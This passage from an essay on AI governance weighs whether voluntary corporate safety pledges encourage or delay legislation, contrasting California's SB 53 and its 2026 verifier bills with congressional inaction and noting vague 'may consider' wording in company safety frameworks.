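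California provides the best evidence for this view. Its SB 53 gave legal force to the safety frameworks that companies had already been writing voluntarily. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two further bills, one creating a legal framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom had proposed such organisations in June 2025. Anthropic backed both bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the result. However, it had also told a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act that it supported that Act's provision for verifiers.

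Critics answer that a pledge reduces the pressure for a law, even though companies remain free to abandon the pledge. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. After more than three years, Congress has passed no such law, and a later administration has rescinded the executive order that followed the commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the Safety Index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

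Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to be acting when it has changed nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only a legal mandate would change that. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the harm from AI requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

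The events of September fit the critics' account fairly well. On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump praised them for policing themselves, and the accord created no new legal duties. But he had already opposed new AI rules, and no one can know whether Congress would have acted without the accord. The White House's attitude may explain both the voluntary accord and the lack of a law.

California has legislated and Congress has not, although both faced much the same companies and the same pledges. This suggests that the pledges did not determine whether legislators acted. Legislators who were willing to act seem to have used the pledges as a starting text, while unwilling ones treated them as a reason to wait.

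Voluntary norms may have more influence on what a law requires than on whether it passes. SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. They found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework says that the developer may consider a pause, the state would struggle to prove that continuing development violated it.
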